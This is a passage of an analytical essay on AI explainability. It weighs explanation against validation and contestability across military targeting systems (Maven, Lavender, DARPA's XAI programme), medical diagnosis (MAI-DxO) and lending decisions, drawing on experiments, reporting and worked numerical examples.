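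Some people also doubt that explanation will remain possible. The military-affairs website War on the Rocks published an argument that AI systems become harder to understand as their strategies become more creative, so commanders may carry out plans they don't understand. This argument concerns advice on strategy, but a claim that a certain building is an arms depot is much easier to check than strategic advice.

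Official commitments to explainability are weak. NATO's first AI strategy made "Explainability and Traceability" a principle and required systems to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". According to the Lieber Institute article, its revised strategy kept the principles but set no goals for explainability. The US-led Political Declaration of 2023, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says that data sources, design procedures and documentation should be "transparent and auditable" but doesn't mention explainability. A provisional text from UN talks in May 2025 calls for measures against automation bias. Those talks concern autonomous weapons, but Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that regulators should also cover systems that only advise.

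### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. Earlier reports had blamed outdated targeting data.

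Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry and AI's exact role was unresolved (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)).

If the data were the main problem, an explanation of how Maven processed them would have helped little, because the software could have worked as designed on an old record. The date of the record and a recent image of the playground would have been more useful. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second program can catch such a mistake if it has newer or independent information, but it will probably repeat the mistake if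 it uses the same database.

### DARPA's four years of research

DARPA, whose chart of accuracy against explainability Rudin criticised, launched its explainable AI programme so that soldiers could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. From 2017 to 2021, eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams worked on tools for analysts, such as saliency methods for images. Others tried to explain the behaviour of autonomous agents, including programs that played strategy games.

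The programme's managers reviewed the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The teams had tested their systems on about 12,700 people, most of them unsupervised, for example through online marketplaces for small tasks. The managers concluded that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make people do worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. This finding is more encouraging than the results of most of the civilian experiments described earlier.

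The managers also reported that training a system to explain itself could improve its performance, contrary to the trade-off shown on DARPA's chart. They found no single method that suited every user and task. Since most participants were online volunteers, the programme did not show how officers would use explanations when choosing targets.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to real conditions in *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026) by replicating the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. They tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who considered possible strikes using information from either the system or human intelligence officers.

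*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants in the first experiment were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from officers than when it came from AI, especially when many civilians might die. The researchers call this algorithmic aversion. When participants received more detail in the second experiment, this gap disappeared. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the paper, describes the detail as three points of source data for each scenario. The researchers conclude that explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. They found no evidence of automation bias.

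The size of the sample and the realism of the system make this stronger evidence about soldiers than any study of apartment prices. But approving more strikes isn't the same as judging them better. Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes, of which 60 are lawful, and that officers approve 70 out of 100 similar recommendations from human analysts. These invented numbers show two ways in which source data could close the gap:

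| | Lawful strikes approved (of 60) | Unlawful strikes approved (of 40) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without source data | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Source data make officers more willing | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Source data improve their judgement | 58 | 12 | 70 |

Researchers can't distinguish the last two rows by comparing approval rates. They would need scenarios with agreed right answers, including some where the source data reveal a mistake.

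The finding about automation bias has a similar weakness. Suppose an officer approves 90% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 80% of those that an AI recommends. She trusts the AI less, but if only 60% deserve approval in each case, she still relies too much on both.

According to the same reader's summary, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. Approval therefore partly reflected who was deciding. Someone already inclined to approve might use three pieces of source data to test the recommendation, or only to justify approving it.

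Distrusting a system that is right can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An explanation that overcame their distrust would have saved everyone on board.

### Approvals in 20 seconds

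The paper repeats reports that the Lavender system identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza war, and that operators approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

This is hard to reconcile with soldiers' distrust of algorithms, but the reports may be wrong. Based on later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

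Both findings could be right. Study participants know that researchers will examine their answers, and they have no queue of targets waiting. In a war, an operator's doubts may matter little if her superiors have told her to accept the list. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures can require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures. An explanation on the operator's screen would then do little good, because she wouldn't have the authority or the time to act on it.

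### Cadets who identified aircraft

In a May 2025 experiment, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a task with right and wrong answers. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was correct.

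When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time, after statistical adjustment, compared with 18% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. The researchers suggest that military training may explain the difference. But the public did the task three years earlier and got only 52% of the practice rounds right, against 77% for the cadets. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice, and adjusting for practice scores may not fully account for this.

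The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to it. The calculation uses 516 rounds, close to the 524 or so expected if it counted every easier round with AI advice (five rounds per cadet, in four of the nine conditions). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept her answer after the AI agreed would then be counted as rejecting correct advice.

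The cadets in this experiment were told how well their adviser had been tested, but received no explanation of any particular recommendation. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when told it wasn't. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Favouring the tested adviser was sensible, but it couldn't improve the cadets' accuracy because the researchers had made the advice equally reliable in both cases.

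### Labels on a gunner's screen

Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied a faster decision, whether to shoot, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They had 81 trainee officers play a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with an object such as a rifle or a camera. Some clips had labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The rules allowed participants to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

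Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. In one set of clips, participants decided correctly much less often when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. Correct labels should have helped most in the camera clips, but they made no measurable difference.

The researchers had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, so participants may have ignored them. With 81 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. And the participants could see the stranger for themselves. An officer who reads that a man three streets away commands a rocket unit cannot see him, so she may rely on the system much more.

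### When explanations make it easier to strike

Explanations could also increase the number of strikes. In *Black Box Warfare*, soldiers' reluctance to act on AI advice disappeared once they saw more detail. If that reluctance was preventing unlawful attacks, removing it would be dangerous. Even if every extra strike were lawful, there could be many of them.

Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany consider this second danger more profound than automation bias. The law permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't find them all. In Shereshevsky's example, a human team finds 100 targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. An army that attacked all of them could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule.

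In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical commentary, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made the mass bombardment of Gaza look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. It says it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality. The reasons given for each strike can't settle this dispute, because they don't show the total harm.

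Shereshevsky and Shany suggest limits that would apply however good the reasons for a strike were. One is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Someone would have to define "high-value", and a defender might respond by placing more fighters among civilians. Shereshevsky says researchers still need to find out whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without AI.

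## Can testing take the place of explanation?

A fixed limit on civilian harm works whether or not anyone can explain why a system chose a target. Some philosophers and doctors think that high-stakes AI in general needs proof that it works more than it needs explanations. Their argument has four steps:

1. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. They used aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder.
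2. Trials justify the use of such drugs by showing that patients who take them do better than patients who don't.
3. After-the-fact explanations of AI are too unreliable to justify a decision about one person.
4. Hospitals and regulators should therefore judge high-stakes AI by rigorous validation, which means testing whether it works on the kind of people it will serve.

### Trusting a process without understanding it

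In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) compared medical AI to drugs. Builders of early medical software had wanted it to justify its advice from medical principles, including knowledge of what causes what. London replied that doctors often lack this knowledge themselves, and that checking that a treatment works can then matter more than explaining why it does.

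Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s many heart-attack survivors took drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. A large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are a false hope for decisions about individual patients. Boris Babic and colleagues made a similar case that year. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they say such explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding" because the black box still makes the decision.

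In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (summarized in Ganapini, 2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the argument a philosophical basis. They hold that a doctor has good reason to believe a result if it comes from a reliable process, even one she can't follow. Signs of reliability include validation, stable results when conditions vary, and a record of past successes and failures. But they don't think reliability is enough to justify acting on the result. For example, a program may correctly detect a tumour, but the patient may still not want surgery.

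Patients can't check a model's reliability. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe a division of labour like the one in science, where experts do the testing and the public is entitled to an assurance that the tests met proper standards. Under this arrangement, the developer has to prove that the model works, so the burden of proof doesn't fall on the patient.

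### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demands for explainable AI can set a double standard, because human decisions are opaque too. People also misreport their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

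This is a good reply to anyone who thinks doctors always explain their reasoning faithfully, but it is a weaker reason to excuse machines from explaining. In US lending, the duty to give reasons dates from the 1970s and applied to human loan officers long before neural networks. Also, a doctor's mistakes affect only her own patients, while a program can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

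Machines are also easier to test than people. An auditor can run a model on a loan application, change only the applicant's race, and run it again in seconds. This test doesn't work on a loan officer, who would remember the first application. So even if people and machines are equally opaque, it makes sense to check machines in ways that are impossible with people.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

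The case for validation has grown stronger because AI now outperforms doctors by wide margins in some tests. Microsoft AI announced one such result in October 2026 in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, along with a paper in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that work together like a panel of doctors. They start with a little information about a patient, ask questions, order tests and revise their diagnosis.

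Microsoft's AI diagnostic system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

If these results held for real patients, a hospital that rejected MAI-DxO because nobody could explain it would give up about 47 correct diagnoses in every 100 hard cases. For loan files and patient records, a readable model is often only a percentage point or two less accurate. But no readable model can do what MAI-DxO does, so a hospital would have to choose between accuracy and explainability.

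*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a simulation in which a language model had the full case and answered questions about the patient. If someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the model made up a plausible result. The 21 doctors in that version were generalists who worked through a text chat and spent about 12 minutes on each case.

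In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. A language model working alone suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. The tests and visits would have cost $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the simulated patient admitted drinking it. A laboratory test then supported the diagnosis, for a total of $795. A doctor could accept that diagnosis based on the admission and the laboratory test, without knowing what led the system to ask about hand sanitizer.

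### What the simulation leaves open

None of the complex cases involved a healthy patient or a minor complaint, so the researchers couldn't measure false positives. A system that always flagged a possible rare disease could do well on such cases and still recommend biopsies for healthy people.

The result also depends on which doctors the system is compared with. Doctors with references scored 14 points higher than doctors without them, which is nearly a quarter of the gap between the unaided doctors and the system. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors weren't specialists working together, as they might on a difficult case in a real hospital.

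The system's lead may also be smaller with real patients' records. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports another 2026 study, in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67% of emergency patients, compared with 55% for physicians. The two studies scored diagnoses differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. The OpenAI model used only text, while doctors also interpret images, sounds and a patient's manner. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes David Reich, a senior hospital doctor in New York, who called the model "quite accurate" but said the open question was how to introduce it in ways that improve care.

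A correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to better treatment, and neither study measured whether it did. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but hasn't given a start date.

The case for accepting an unexplained system is stronger when a doctor makes the decision, because she can order another test before treating the patient if the system's diagnosis surprises her. A 2025 review led by Blackman finds compelling reasons to discourage black boxes that act on their own, but not all medical AI that lacks explanations.

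### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The comparison with drugs sets a much higher standard than most medical AI meets. Drug makers usually have to run trials on patients, whereas Lunde found studies of patient outcomes for almost none of the AI devices cleared in the US. Most developers test whether a program's answers match a set of known answers, which is closer to testing a drug in a laboratory than on patients.

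A model's accuracy can also vary between hospitals, depending on the scanner, how staff keep records and the treatments patients have already had, whereas a pill contains the same ingredients everywhere. Huang and Grote note that a test result predicts future performance only if the test is large enough and the new cases resemble the old ones. Developers can monitor results after release and build in warnings for unfamiliar inputs. Some researchers think such measures catch failures on new kinds of cases more efficiently than explanations do.

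The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk is a harder case for supporters of validation. The usual accuracy test would have counted its predictions as correct. A trial that used the model to decide whom to send home could have exposed the fault, but only after asthmatic patients had gone without intensive care, and some might have died. Doctors found the fault before anyone was harmed because they could read a rule that showed it.

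### Averages and small groups

High overall accuracy can hide poor results for a small group, such as the patients over 75 in the earlier X-ray example. Testing that group separately would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to check it and had enough cases.

Rare errors require very large tests. If a program makes no dangerous mistakes in n independent cases, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its true rate of such mistakes is below

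3 ÷ n

If a system makes no mistakes in 300 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 cases without a mistake. The developer would need about as many more for each group of patients that needs the same assurance.

### Decisions that hide their own mistakes

Researchers in a drug trial find out what happened both to the patients who took the drug and to those who didn't, but a lender sees only what happened to the people it approved.

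Lenders could find out how many good borrowers they refuse by approving a random sample of the people their model rejects. If a lender approved 200 of them and 150 repaid, it would estimate that three-quarters of its refusals were mistaken, give or take about six percentage points. It would also lose money on 50 loans, and some of those borrowers would end up in debt they couldn't manage.

An army can't test a targeting system by firing at a random sample of the people the system cleared. It could have analysts take their time and independently check a random sample of recommended targets before any strike, but they might still lack the information to determine who was in a building. Validation is therefore weakest in targeting, where errors are most serious.

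### Are explanations as unreliable as the argument needs?

The claim that explanations are unreliable for single cases has strong support, including the JAMA trial in which heat maps did little to protect doctors from biased models. But critics of explanation can take it too far. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand what a black box does, work with it more accurately and justify their decisions. The evidence that explanations make doctors more accurate is thin, though, and an approximate explanation is a poor justification if the doctor can't tell whether it is right about her patient.

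The better defence is that explanations have other uses. For example, researchers used them to find the shortcuts in COVID-19 models. The claim also doesn't apply to interpretable models, whose explanations are exact. It is therefore a reason for hospitals not to rely on a heat map for one patient, but not a reason to stop examining how a model works before they use it.

### Why accuracy gives nobody grounds for a challenge

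The objection from contestability is that even a perfectly conducted trial doesn't help someone challenge a wrong decision. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that its model is 95% accurate, she still doesn't know whether her rejection is one of the 5% of decisions it gets wrong, and the figure gives her no grounds for an appeal.

Huang and Grote give the example of a vegan called Yaojun. A well-tested model predicts that he has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual explanation says the risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. This seems plausible because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but the pattern doesn't fit Yaojun, who has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. He can use the explanation to dispute the prediction, which he couldn't do with the accuracy figure, but only because he knows about iron, anaemia and his own disorder.

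Most explanations don't provide even that much. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, which looks for a few facts about a person that are enough to keep the decision the same in nearly all similar cases. They asked what an applicant could prove if an explanation clashed with common sense. They found that even if common sense was right, she could prove only that the model was wrong somewhere among cases like hers.

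Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns $40,000, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved her at $40,500. If two people this similar deserve the same decision, the lender must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the person who earns $40,500, not refusing the applicant. LIME gives even weaker evidence of a wrong decision. If it shows that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, the model has probably misjudged the risk of some similar applicant, but that error might not change anyone's decision.

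### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. These include a mistake in the applicant's file that changes the result once corrected, and relevant information that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Similarly, a student whose work a program flags for cheating could produce her early drafts.

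The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender trains 100 models in the same way, varying only choices that it has no strong reason to make one way or the other, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. Either refusing or approving is correct given her file. If refusing is correct, 30% of the models are wrong about her, and if approving is correct, 70% are. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

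chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that refuse, share that approve)

This assumes that her file is accurate and that the lender has no reason to think the model it used is better than the others. It also doesn't measure errors that all the models share. If all 100 had learned the same false pattern, they would agree, and the formula would give zero.

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for contestability, requiring only enough information to trigger a review rather than to reverse the decision. Some counterfactuals could meet that standard by themselves, such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." Freiesleben and colleagues reach a bleaker conclusion partly because they set discrimination aside and consider only whether the prediction was mistaken.

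The counterfactual that would reveal discrimination is hard to get. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With five characteristics that the employer is not allowed to consider, there are 31 combinations of changes to check, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging one and disclose a harmless one instead, such as that a PhD would have helped.

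Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. The number of questions would have to be limited, since someone who could ask thousands might reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Case workers also cost money, and people who learn how a model works may game it.

### What to give the person affected

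Some of the most useful information is not an explanation of the model at all:

- *The data used.* Huang and Grote describe a woman whose bank rejects her mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual might happen to reveal the error, but showing her the record would do so much more reliably.
- *Known error rates for similar cases.* A patient could learn that 150 of the last 200 people with similar films and scores turned out to have a tumour. Someone has to decide which cases count as similar, and a lender can't give such a figure for people it always refuses.
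- *The model's uncertainty about this case.* An applicant whom 30 of 100 equally good models would approve has a much better argument for a second look than one whom all 100 would refuse.
- *Review by a person with the power to overturn the decision.* The reviewer needs time and, if possible, information that the model lacked. A reviewer who reads the same file and is less accurate than the model may replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

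Freiesleben and colleagues think European privacy law arguably already entitles people to much of this. They acknowledge that providing it would be expensive and might expose trade secrets, but they question whether an organisation that can't support a challenge should automate the decision at all.

### Which safeguard catches which error?

| Safeguard | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Reliance on something that shouldn't count, such as a metal marker or an applicant's race | Wrong answers with sensible-looking reasons, and faults that an unfaithful explanation hides |
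| Testing | High error rates among people like those in the test | Errors in small groups, in new conditions or where nobody learns the outcome |
| Uncertainty estimates | Borderline cases and, with some methods, unfamiliar ones | Confident mistakes, including those that all similar models make |
| Outside audit | Faults that the owner overlooked or had a reason to hide | Faults outside the auditor's sample or access, and changes made after the audit |

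An uncertainty estimate might not have exposed the fault in the pneumonia model, because the networks had probably all learned the same pattern. An auditor would have found the fault only if they had thought to change the asthma entry.

If an applicant is refused a loan because her income was mistyped, testing and audits of the model won't reveal the error, since the model is working as designed. A faithful explanation will correctly give low income as the reason for the refusal. But the applicant can spot the mistake immediately if the lender shows her the number it used.
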